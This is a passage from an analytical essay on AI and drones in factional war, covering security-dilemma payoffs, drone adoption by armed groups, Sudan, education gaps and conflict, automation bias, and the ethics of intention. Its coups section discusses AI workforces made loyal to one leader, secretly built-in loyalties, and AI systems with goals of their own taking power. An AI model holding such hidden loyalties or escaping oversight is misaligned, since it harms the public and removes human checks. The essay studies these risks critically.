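| **North holds back** | 8, 8 | 0, 9 |
| **North arms** | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

If South holds back, North scores 9 by arming and 8 by holding back, because a faction with the only drones can destroy its rival's forces before they become dangerous. If South arms, North scores 4 by arming and 0 by holding back. North therefore arms regardless of what it expects South to do, and South reasons the same way. So both arm and score 4, although both would have scored 8 if neither had armed.

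If outside powers promise to punish any attacker, the score for arming alone falls from 9 to 6. A faction now does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since it scores 8 instead of 6. If it doesn't trust its rival, it still arms, because it would score 4 instead of 0 if the rival armed. If North thinks South will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 8*p* from holding back and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from arming, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence North arms, even though it doesn't want to attack and South may not want to either.

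To remove the result altogether, somebody must also make it safe to be the unarmed side. If shelters, radio jammers and a believable promise of help raise the unarmed side's score from 0 to 5, holding back scores higher whether the rival holds back (8 against 6) or arms (5 against 4). Protection by itself wouldn't be enough, because arming alone would still score 9, and each faction would arm if it expected the other not to.

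Posen says the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the same forces serve for both. Small drones meet the second condition, since a drone that watches the road for raiders can also drop a grenade on the next village. But Posen set aside technology other than nuclear weapons and thought where groups lived mattered more. He expected groups to judge one another by their cohesion and past behaviour, because most would be fighting with infantry. Software could make that judgement harder, since a neighbouring group can't tell from the outside what a drone's program allows it to do.

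Temporary advantages add to the danger. In 1991 Serbia was much stronger than Croatia but expected the gap to close, and Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets that only a quick offensive could relieve. In Posen's account, these conditions gave Serbia a reason to fight early. A lead in drones may not last even that long, because rivals can buy the same models.

Fear also leads to attacks on civilians. Posen describes small armed bands that terrorise the other group's towns to make people leave, while political leaders deny responsibility. He notes that even machine guns and mortars greatly increase the harm such bands can do. These attacks are deliberate, though the build-up of arms may be a structural harm, with nobody in particular to blame.

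Posen's theory has a mixed record in Ukraine. In 1993 he thought war with Russia was fairly unlikely, partly because Soviet nuclear weapons were still on Ukrainian soil, and he warned that Russian nationalists might become much more assertive once those weapons were gone. His warning was sound, since Ukraine gave them up and Russia attacked in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. But he also argued that Russia, with three times Ukraine's people and wealth, had little defensive reason to attack, so fear explains Ukraine's arming better than Russia's invasion. Some factions have grievances, such as unequal schooling between groups. Others want territory or power, and reassurance doesn't stop those that arm in order to conquer.

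### Weapons in a hurry

The same payoffs can describe testing, where "arm" means using a new targeting program now and "hold back" means testing it for another two months. A faction that keeps testing while its rival attacks may lose people the program could have saved, so both factions use their programs early.

Suppose a fault makes a program attack the wrong thing once in 1,000 uses. Testers need about 3,000 realistic trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 60 days at 50 trials a day. If the enemy's new jammers force an update every 30 days, testers have time for only 1,500 trials and will miss the fault about 22% of the time. Each update can also introduce new faults. Testers would need about 61,000 trials to have the same 95% chance of finding an error as rare as the Patriot's in 2003, which was roughly one false alarm in 20,500 friendly flights.

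Small Wars Journal reports that armed groups have cut their innovation cycles from years to months, moving from modified commercial drones to thermal imaging, strike drones flown through a live video feed, and models steered through a fibre-optic cable. This is evidence that they are hurrying, but not of how many people untested weapons have killed by mistake, and armed groups don't publish accident reports. The effect of competition on safety is better documented in peacetime. Uber's engineers, for example, switched off an emergency brake partly because they feared comparison with competitors.

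Conflict between factions can increase harm that originates in machines as well as deliberate misuse. It also increases reckless use when commanders skip testing despite knowing the risks.

### How armed groups get drones

Until about 2013, only the more capable armed groups could fly drones. Then commercial models improved enough for almost anyone to use them. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2024), Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, who study political violence at Texas Tech University, assembled data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 to find out why some adopted drones and others didn't.

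Earlier research had suggested that the typical drone user was a jihadist group that held territory in the Middle East and had Iran's support. Chávez and Swed found that Iranian sponsorship made adoption more likely, but that a group's ties to other organisations were the best predictor. Drug traffickers and groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to adopt drones. The obvious explanation for the effect of ties is that allies pass on parts and know-how, though well-connected groups may also have more money or better leaders, and a statistical association can't fully separate these explanations.

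Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, seem to get drones and training through their ties with other groups. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). A researcher cited in the article says jihadists in the region get commercial drones through smuggling networks and have had some training from foreign fighters. JNIM has also coordinated attacks with Tuareg separatists in northern Mali, and about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were reportedly training those separatists. Analysts think skills may have passed between JNIM and the separatists, but no source links JNIM directly to the Ukrainians. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have responded by buying armed Turkish drones, much as the security dilemma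 would predict.

Worldwide, 469 non-state armed groups used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, and 58 of them did so for the first time that year, according to *What's driving conflict today* by ACLED, which records violent events around the world. Most of these groups probably attack rarely, since War on the Rocks reports that over 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

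Counts of drone attacks in Colombia vary by source, so any single figure is uncertain. The country's security forces recorded two attacks in 2023, 119 in 2024, 277 in 2025 and 292 in 2026 up to mid-September, according to Infobae's *Grupos armados en Colombia han realizado 292 ataques con drones* (2026). For 2025, The Guardian gives one count of 149 and another, from the defence ministry, of 333. All three counts show a steep rise. The attacks that the security forces recorded from 2024 onward killed 31 people, or about one for every 22 attacks, and 25 of the dead were soldiers or police officers.

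There is little evidence that armed groups have taken the further step to autonomy. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* quotes an analyst who says that AI tools help fighters' drones avoid detection and jamming. The tool named in the article is Mistral, a language model that groups can run offline to search for information or write training material, which is very different from picking targets. United Nations sanctions monitors describe cruder methods, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). JNIM mostly drops mortar rounds and hand grenades from commercial drones, and none of the three main jihadist affiliates in the region has used fibre-optic drones or swarms.

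Factions have a reason to want drones with more autonomy. A jammer cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself doesn't need the link. So although jammers would make it safer for a faction to stay unarmed, they also encourage its enemies to adopt autonomy. A News reports that the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

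### Sudan

Sudan's civil war began on 15 April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Both sides have armed drones. The army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF, according to ACLED figures and analysis in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

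Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including both fighters and civilians. Deaths rose 600% from 2024 while drone attacks rose 81%, so deaths per attack almost quadrupled. Larger weapons, more crowded targets or better reporting could explain this. In the first ten months of 2026, drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN human rights monitors documented, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026). Monitors can't document every death, and they may miss killings on the ground in places they can't reach.

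Ground forces carried out the worst violence of 2025. In October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, after an 18-month siege, according to ACLED's *El Fasher and Kordofan* (2025). *World Report 2026; Sudan* reports that RSF fighters carried out mass killings of people trying to flee. In April they had killed between 300 and 1,500 people in attacks on the Zamzam camp. The army dropped unguided bombs on residential areas.

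None of these accounts says that software chose the victims. The war in Sudan is strong evidence that a civil war spreads drones and that both sides use them to kill. But like the attacks in Kherson, it isn't evidence about AI, because pilots can fly armed drones by remote control without AI.

### Seizing power with fewer people

A faction that wants to take over a country usually needs thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

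Their argument begins with the observation that even dictators rely on others, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If AI systems could do that work better than people, a leader would no longer need anyone who might refuse. The three researchers concentrate on future systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They identify three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier:

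- Institutional leaders could make a whole AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of leading AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes how plotters might subvert an existing army, a private group might build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

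Plotters gain from needing fewer people to carry out a coup. If a coup needs 20 army units and each has a 95% chance of obeying, all 20 will obey only about 36% of the time. If it needs three, all three will obey about 86% of the time. Real units don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and an apparent success can persuade doubters to join, but the advantage of needing fewer people remains.

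One objection is that the plotters would have to trust their AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a participant argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power. The plotters would be relying on AI to seize control and couldn't easily use people to watch over it. If the plan failed this way, everybody else would still be in danger, because a deliberate use would have become a machine-originated harm on an enormous scale. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one could still try.

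A coup also requires physical force. AI that can plan a coup still can't occupy a parliament building, and the drone attacks in Kherson needed human pilots. Plotters would need many armed machines that work without crews, and would have to obtain them without alarming rivals. They may also lose exclusive access to the AI, and another faction with a similar system could resist them. These objections make a coup of this kind unlikely soon, but they depend on the current limits of robots and on competition between AI developers, and either could change.

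Human refusal is also a weaker safeguard than the argument implies. El Fasher's attackers had to carry out the killings themselves, and enough of them were willing. AI would matter most where a leader's own forces would refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd of their own people. It could also help a small ethnic faction rule a large population without recruiting from it. The group's size and cohesion, which Posen considered its main military strength, would then matter less.

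### Rich states, or whatever weapon is at hand

If conflict between factions drives the lethal use of AI, such use should be concentrated where rivalry is most violent. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) reports about 244,600 deaths in organised violence in 2025. It also counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state that year, the most since its records begin in 1946. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025.

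| Kind of violence in 2025 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting that involves at least one state | About 153,000 | 63% |
| Attacks on civilians by a state or armed group | About 76,500 | 31% |
| Fighting between non-state groups | About 14,500 | 6% |

The 153,000 figure comes from Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of the Uppsala data. The institute's web page for the report gives a total of more than 255,000, but the three categories add up to almost exactly what Uppsala reports. The table sorts deaths by who was fighting, so it can't show how many involved AI.

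The documented cases largely support the objection that wealth matters more than division, and that the richest states do most of the killing with AI. Israel and the United States have used AI to help choose thousands of targets, and no armed group is known to have anything comparable. Part of this gap may be due to visibility, because American officials describe Maven in public and the RSF gives no such briefings. But a system like Maven also needs satellites, data centres and engineers, which a militia can't get by smuggling.

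Wealth explains who has the software better than it explains who uses it to kill. Japan and Switzerland are rich, but neither is at war. A government also doesn't need to be rich to kill with drones. In Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the Americas, security forces' drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch figures reported by Greater Belize Media. Russia's war against Ukraine, which caused about 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025, combines a violent rivalry with two large arms industries. If AI targeting becomes cheap and reliable, it is likely to kill the most people in wars like that one.

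Another sceptic could reply that factions fight with whatever weapons they have, so AI changes little. The figures on civilian deaths support this. Governments killed almost 5,900 of the 76,500 people who died in attacks on civilians in 2025, so armed groups killed more than nine in ten. Most of the year's increase came from Sudan. Even if only half of the 76,500 died there, that would be about 14 times the number killed by drones in Sudan that year. Across Africa, conventional air raids cause about 80% of deaths from aircraft and drones, La Región reports. Chávez and Swed's finding that more violent groups adopt drones also fits this view, because the violence may have come first.

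Still, a weapon that isn't needed for a massacre can make other killings possible. The RSF could kill people in El Fasher with rifles once it had taken the city, but rifles can't reach someone hundreds of kilometres behind the army's lines. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, judges that accessible drones have given non-state groups an advantage over African governments. The sceptic is right so far about AI among armed groups, since their drones still depend mainly on pilots. If a faction's drone attacks multiplied while its number of pilots stayed the same, that would be the first good evidence against the sceptic's view.

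## How unequal education affects who uses AI in war and who is harmed

*Group inequality in education*, a difference in schooling between ethnic, religious or regional groups, is one of the grievances that can set factions against each other. A country where some people are graduates and others never finished primary school has inequality between individuals, but it has no group inequality if every group has the same mix of the two.

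No published study appears to measure directly how unequal education affects the use of AI in war. A researcher would have to compare schooling with records of which attacks involved AI, and armies keep those records secret. Existing research covers four narrower effects. Unequal schooling may make civil war more likely. Education trains the people who build weapons. AI may let untrained people do work that used to need training, and what operators know about AI affects how far they trust it.

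### Schooling gaps and civil war

Omoeva and Buckner (*Does horizontal education inequality lead to violent conflict?*, 2015) tested the first effect with data from 95 countries. They calculated the average years of schooling among 15- to 24-year-olds in each large ethnic or religious group, then checked whether a new civil conflict began in the next five years. A conflict counted if fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year. They controlled for national income, population, type of government, wealth inequality and time since the last conflict.

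The group Gini measures educational inequality between groups, and is zero when every group has the same average schooling. With two groups, it equals the product of their population shares and the gap in average years of schooling, divided by the national average. If 70% of young people average nine years of school and the other 30% average six, the national average is 8.1 years and the group Gini is 0.7 × 0.3 × 3 ÷ 8.1, or about 0.078. That is close to the average for ethnic groups in the data.

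In the 2000s, a one-standard-deviation increase in the group Gini was a rise from about 0.054 to 0.101. With this example's group sizes and average schooling, the gap would grow from about two years to about four. In the researchers' preferred model, an increase of this size multiplied the odds of a new conflict by 2.75. The estimated probability rose less, from 6.6% to 12.3%, or about six more conflicts for every 100 countries over five years.

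The results for earlier decades are much less tidy. This table gives the estimated probability of a new conflict within five years.

| Decade | Inequality one standard deviation below average | Average inequality | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12.4% | 15.0% | 17.9% |
| 1970s | 19.5% | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| 1980s | 29.1% | 16.1% | 8.2% |
| 1990s | 14.0% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
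| 2000s | 3.4% | 6.6% | 12.3% |

From the 1970s to the 1990s, countries with more unequal education had fewer new conflicts, and there was no significant link when all the decades were pooled. Omoeva and Buckner suggest that being shut out of school harms a person's prospects more once nearly everyone else attends. This could explain why the effect grew, but not why it was reversed in the 1980s. Some of the reversal could be measurement error, because the figures for earlier decades come largely from later surveys of older people. When Omoeva and Buckner dropped estimates that reached back more than 20 years, the effect in the 2000s shrank to 2.07 and became less certain.

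Educational gaps between regions predicted conflict across the whole period from 1970, but the models used only about 155 observations. Another limitation is that the main dataset includes just four of the 19 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, where armed groups carry out most of their drone attacks.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that the schooling gap came first. UNICEF and FHI 360's *Education Inequality and Violent Conflict* (2016), which summarises the same research project, describes a cycle in which unequal schooling raises the risk of conflict and conflict then makes schooling more unequal. Good government could also produce both fairer schools and peace. Rohner and Saia (2019), in *Education and Conflict*, avoided some of these problems by studying a school-building programme in Indonesia. They collected data on political violence in 289 districts and found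 that the new schools reduced it. But they tested the effect of the amount of schooling, not the gap between groups, and they acknowledge that more education could increase discontent where graduates can't find work.

*Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (Østby, Urdal and Dupuy, 2018) reviewed 42 statistical studies published between 1996 and 2016. More education at every level was associated with less armed conflict of most kinds, according to a press release on the review, the American Educational Research Association's *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018). A lack of schooling among men was the strongest predictor of conflict, and gaps in schooling between ethnic and religious groups also seemed to contribute. The reviewers were surprised to find no studies on whether the content or quality of schooling affects conflict.

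A schooling gap has probably made civil war somewhat more likely in recent decades, though the evidence in the table isn't strong. Its effect on the use of AI in war is even weaker, because a war can involve AI only if at least one side has the software or can get it.

### Educated militants

The economist Alan Krueger (not the AI researcher David Krueger) and the Middle East scholar Jitka Malečková found little support for the idea that poorly educated people do more of the killing, even if poorly educated countries have more wars. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003) used biographies of 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, who died between 1982 and 1994, and compared them with 120,796 Lebanese people of similar age.

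Krueger and Malečková had schooling data for only 78 of the Hezbollah fighters. Of these, 47% had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38% of the population. The margin of error on the 47% is about 11 points, so the gap could be chance. It also became statistically insignificant once they allowed for where people lived. The biographies came from Hezbollah's own newspaper, and most of the men died attacking military posts or in other fighting that many people wouldn't call terrorism. The data therefore don't show that education makes people join, but they are some evidence against the idea that a lack of education does.

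Other groups fit the same pattern. Krueger and Malečková cite a study in which Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and attended college. The 27 members they list from a Jewish underground that attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s include teachers, engineers, a chemist and a computer programmer.

There are two proposed explanations for the link between education and terrorism. Educated people are more active in politics of every kind, and terrorism may be a violent form of political activity. Armed groups can also choose the most capable volunteers. Urdal, who co-wrote the 2018 review, favours the second explanation and argues that restricting education would be a poor way to fight terrorism.

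National averages and individual profiles can point in opposite directions without either being wrong. Imagine two countries, each with a million young adults:

| | Country A, at war | Country B, at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults with secondary schooling | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Young adults without it | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| Militants per 10,000 with secondary schooling | 15 | 1.5 |
| Militants per 10,000 without it | 10 | 1 |
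| Total militants | 1,100 | 130 |

The better-educated country has about an eighth as many militants, but in both countries a person with secondary schooling is 50% more likely to be one. Schooling is therefore associated with peace in a comparison of the two countries, and with violence in a comparison of militants with their neighbours. Both findings are right, because the first comparison depends mostly on whether there is a war to join and the second on who joins it. Krueger and Malečková's article contains both patterns, since it cites research in which countries that sent more boys to secondary school had fewer civil wars.

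The subject militants studied seems to matter, as well as how long they studied. Gambetta and Hertog found in *Engineers of jihad* that engineers are overrepresented among Islamist radicals but absent from left-wing extremism, where social science and humanities students are prominent. They had earlier compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 who had been to university and whose subject could be identified, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries.

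Gambetta and Hertog doubted that armed groups had so many engineers because they recruited them to build bombs. They found no evidence that groups chose recruits for technical skill, and a group needs only a few bomb-makers. In Hamas, many engineers held management jobs unrelated to engineering. Gambetta and Hertog thought it more likely that engineering attracts people who like order and hierarchy, and that engineers in many Islamic countries had struggled to find the careers they expected. Saudi Arabia was an exception, with one engineer among the nine Saudis whose subject they knew. Saudi engineers may have had better prospects, which would fit the explanation about careers.

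None of this research is about AI, and the militants in it acted long before language models existed. The people who have done most to bring AI into war are not militants but the engineers and data scientists who built systems like Lavender and Maven for governments, and a country can't produce many such specialists without good universities. A faction whose children have been kept out of school therefore tends to have more reason to fight than its rival but fewer people who could build such a system. That shortage would matter less if AI could do the engineers' work.

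### Whether AI can replace training

The nearest evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless substitute. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

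Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so they overestimated both the novices and the AI.

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. There were only nine successes in total, so the true success rate in the AI group could have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range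 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement after watching it. People who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check. The AI group's confidence in its tools fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

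AI helped much more with computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

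Later analysis makes the laboratory result look less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on experience wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using them. Better advice should raise success rates, but it's unclear by how much, since novices may still fail to follow it.

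Applying the biology findings to war takes some guesswork. Assembling and flying drones requires hands-on practice, as the novices' laboratory work did, so foreign trainers may help a militia more than a chatbot would. Work done entirely at a computer, such as writing software or sorting intelligence, is more like Zhang's tests, so there a small group with poor schooling might gain a lot from AI.

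AI agents could further weaken the link with schooling. The people in these trials had to understand a model's advice well enough to act on it, but someone using an agent only has to give it a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without a person guiding each step. Specialists had set up that test and nobody had picked the target, so the attack doesn't show that an untrained person could direct such agents against a chosen enemy. But it does make it risky to assume that a faction without trained hackers can't carry out a serious cyberattack.

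People who rely on AI can perform worse when they lose access to it. UA.News' *After AI help, participants skipped tasks without chatbot more often* describes three randomised experiments in which a total of 1,222 people solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Those who started with a chatbot and then lost it without warning went on to skip more questions or get more wrong than people who had never had one, especially if the chatbot had supplied answers and not just hints. Each test lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show a lasting loss of skill. But an enemy can jam a soldier's connection and a company can cut off a customer, so an army that used AI in place of training could be left with untrained soldiers and no AI.

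The benefits of training and AI can also add up. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with Bocconi University, involving more than 1,000 students, in which ChatGPT and a course in causal reasoning improved students' work in different ways. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it has an interest in this result, and university assignments are very different from choosing military targets. If the result does apply to military work, well-trained armies would also gain from AI, and the gap between them and poorly trained ones might not narrow.

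### What operators know about AI

An operator deciding whether to accept a machine's advice needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects this decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, which they were told came from either a person or an AI system, and could change their answer.

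People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make an operator worse, because a recruit who was suspicious of the machine may learn just enough to trust it too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, having learnt how to use their system but not how often it erred.

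These findings call for caution because the participants were members of the public and nobody died if they chose wrongly. Horowitz and Kahn could also randomly assign advice from an AI, but not knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be better at statistics or more used to checking their work, in which case a course on AI alone wouldn't make others behave like them.

Teaching operators to distrust machines would not solve the problem, because they can also reject correct data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when it believed its own shouted reports instead. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 objects and gets 900 right. An operator who accepts every answer makes 100 errors. A trained operator who catches half of the machine's mistakes but overrules 5% of its correct answers makes 50 + 45 = 95 errors, only five fewer. If the operator overrules only 2% of the correct answers,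 the total falls to 68, so most of the improvement in this example comes from overruling fewer correct answers.

A lecture probably can't teach operators when to distrust the machine. They would need to practice on cases in which it is sometimes wrong, be told afterwards which cases those were, and know how rare real targets are. An army needs people who understand the system well enough to design such exercises, and countries with few AI specialists may have to rely on the manufacturer's training and claims. But national expertise is useful only if it reaches the operators. The United States had plenty of specialists in 2003, and its crews still didn't know when to distrust the machine.

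### Communities with few specialists

Education also affects what people can do when someone else uses AI against them. There is little research on this, so most of what follows is inference from the cases already described.

A government can buy some defences from abroad, as Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger bought Turkish drones. It then depends on the seller for repairs and for software changes when the enemy adapts. A country with its own engineers can make those changes itself, probably sooner. But expertise does not fully protect civilians. Ukraine has a capable drone industry, yet Russian drone pilots still hunted people through the streets of Kherson. In Gaza, residents could not see the scores that Lavender gave them or correct a mistake, and better schooling would not have changed that.

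Within a country, a group with few graduates will probably have few members in the offices that build and check the army's software. If the software flags that group's habits as suspicious, there may be nobody on the staff who recognises them as ordinary. For example, it might flag people who often change phones, when a family living in the war zone could have explained why people there do so. Unequal schooling could therefore affect who gets killed, even if the excluded group never took up arms, though no one has measured this effect.

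Documenting harm also takes specialists. AP's satellite analysis of the Minab school strike and Human Rights Watch's work on Israeli military data both depended on trained staff. People in a poor region may lack the equipment and training for such work, and may have to hope that a foreign organisation investigates. Deaths that nobody investigates are missing from the figures researchers use to judge how dangerous AI is.

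Even so, local people often know things that satellite images don't show. The most detailed count of the dead at Minab was a local one. Investigators need witnesses more than programmers to prove that a school was destroyed and who was in it. Programmers become essential when investigators ask whether software helped choose the building, but even well-trained outsiders can rarely answer that without the army's records.

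Unequal expertise may matter most when rules are written. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. Unequal expertise isn't the only reason, since some of the initiatives came from clubs of rich states such as the G7. The initiatives also dealt mainly with civilian AI, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are open to many more governments.

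A delegation at such talks needs to judge technical claims as well as legal ones. If a military power says that its operators can always cancel an attack in time, a diplomat without technical advice can't easily tell whether that is true, or what test would show it. A small country can hire consultants, but many of the people who know these systems best have worked for the armies and companies that the rules are meant to restrain.

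## Whether intention changes the wrong and the blame

People who write rules for AI in war have to decide whether an army that kills civilians by mistake has done the same wrong as one that kills them on purpose. Most people feel that it hasn't, and criminal law largely makes the same distinction. But some philosophers think this feeling is a judgement about the killer rather than the killing, and many careless killings go unpunished under the law. With autonomous weapons, there may be deaths for which nobody deserves blame.

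### Intended harm and foreseen harm

Under the *doctrine of double effect*, causing a harm as a side effect of something good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The usual modern example compares two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

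Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions, all of which the tactical bomber can meet:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral. Destroying a munitions factory is an ordinary act of war.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. The pilot would be glad to find the neighbouring houses empty.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one. The factory stops making shells whether or not a neighbour dies.
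4. The agent has a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect. Stopping the shells must be worth the deaths.

Under the strict Catholic version of the doctrine of double effect, no good result can justify terror bombing, because the bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work. Under a weaker, secular version, intended harm can sometimes be justified but needs a better reason than foreseen harm does.

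Michael Walzer, who writes on just war, added that soldiers must accept some extra risk, or give up some advantage, to reduce the harm they foresee. An officer who regrets the errors in a software-generated target list but won't spend an hour checking it doesn't meet this condition.

It can be hard to say what is part of a plan and what is a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber needs people only to seem dead until the war is over, so the bomber could claim that their actual deaths are a side effect. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims to gain something from their involvement. By this test, an army that bombs a militant at home isn't using his family, since their presence doesn't help kill him. But if the Israeli army bombed residential towers so that frightened civilians would put pressure on Hamas,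 as some intelligence sources said, it was using the residents.

Judgements about intention can also be circular. Joshua Knobe's research shows that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks a strike was wrong may therefore see intention in it, and then cite the intention as proof that the strike was wrong.

### The pilot who asks for advice

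Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that intention had no place in deciding what a person may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would be intending. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his motives won't help him decide.

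T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Killing is normally forbidden, with an exception in war for attacks likely to destroy enemy forces or their equipment. Frightening the public doesn't fall under that exception, so terror bombing is impermissible because of what it is likely to achieve. The bomber's intention shows what is wrong with the way he decided, and it may be a good reason to take away his command, but it isn't what makes the bombing wrong.

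### The same strike twice

Suppose a missile destroys a house and kills 12 civilians. In the terror strike, an officer chose the house because he wanted the neighbourhood to flee. In the classifier strike, a program labelled the same house a command post, and an officer checked the evidence as carefully as he could and believed the label.

Double effect easily condemns the terror strike, but it fits the classifier strike less well. The doctrine covers side effects that a person foresees, so it is better suited to a case where an officer targets a real militant and foresees that the family next door will die. In the classifier strike, the officer foresaw no civilian deaths, and the deaths were not a side effect, because he meant to kill the people in the house and was wrong about who they were. If he has a defence, it is that he did not know they were civilians.

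On Thomson's approach, by contrast, both strikes were impermissible, because the house had no military value and an adviser who knew all the facts would have told both officers not to fire. The officer in the classifier strike still has an excuse that the other lacks. On Scanlon's account, the classifier strike may have been permissible, since the officer had good reason to expect a military gain.

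The officers in this comparison also differ in what they know, so it doesn't isolate the effect of intention. Suppose instead that the house does contain a command post, important enough to make 12 civilian deaths proportionate, and that both officers know who lives there. One officer wants to destroy the command post, while the other wants the neighbours dead and is pleased to have a lawful excuse. Both give the same order. Under double effect, the second officer acts wrongly, but according to Thomson and Scanlon, he does something permissible for a vile reason.

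The critics seem right about the decision to approve this strike. A lawyer reviewing it needs to know about the building, the people inside and the alternatives. If the strike is unacceptable, having a kinder officer order it would not make it acceptable.

But intention usually affects what happens next. If the neighbours go out for the evening, the officer who wants to destroy the command post will fire while they are away, and the officer who wants them dead will wait until they come back. Scanlon accepts that an intention can matter because of what it lets us predict. Over a long campaign, two armies with the same weapons and different aims won't kill the same people, even if a single strike by each looks identical.

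Good intentions are not enough either, because customary law requires an attacker to give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances don't permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber never mention such a duty.

### The guilty mind in the Rome Statute

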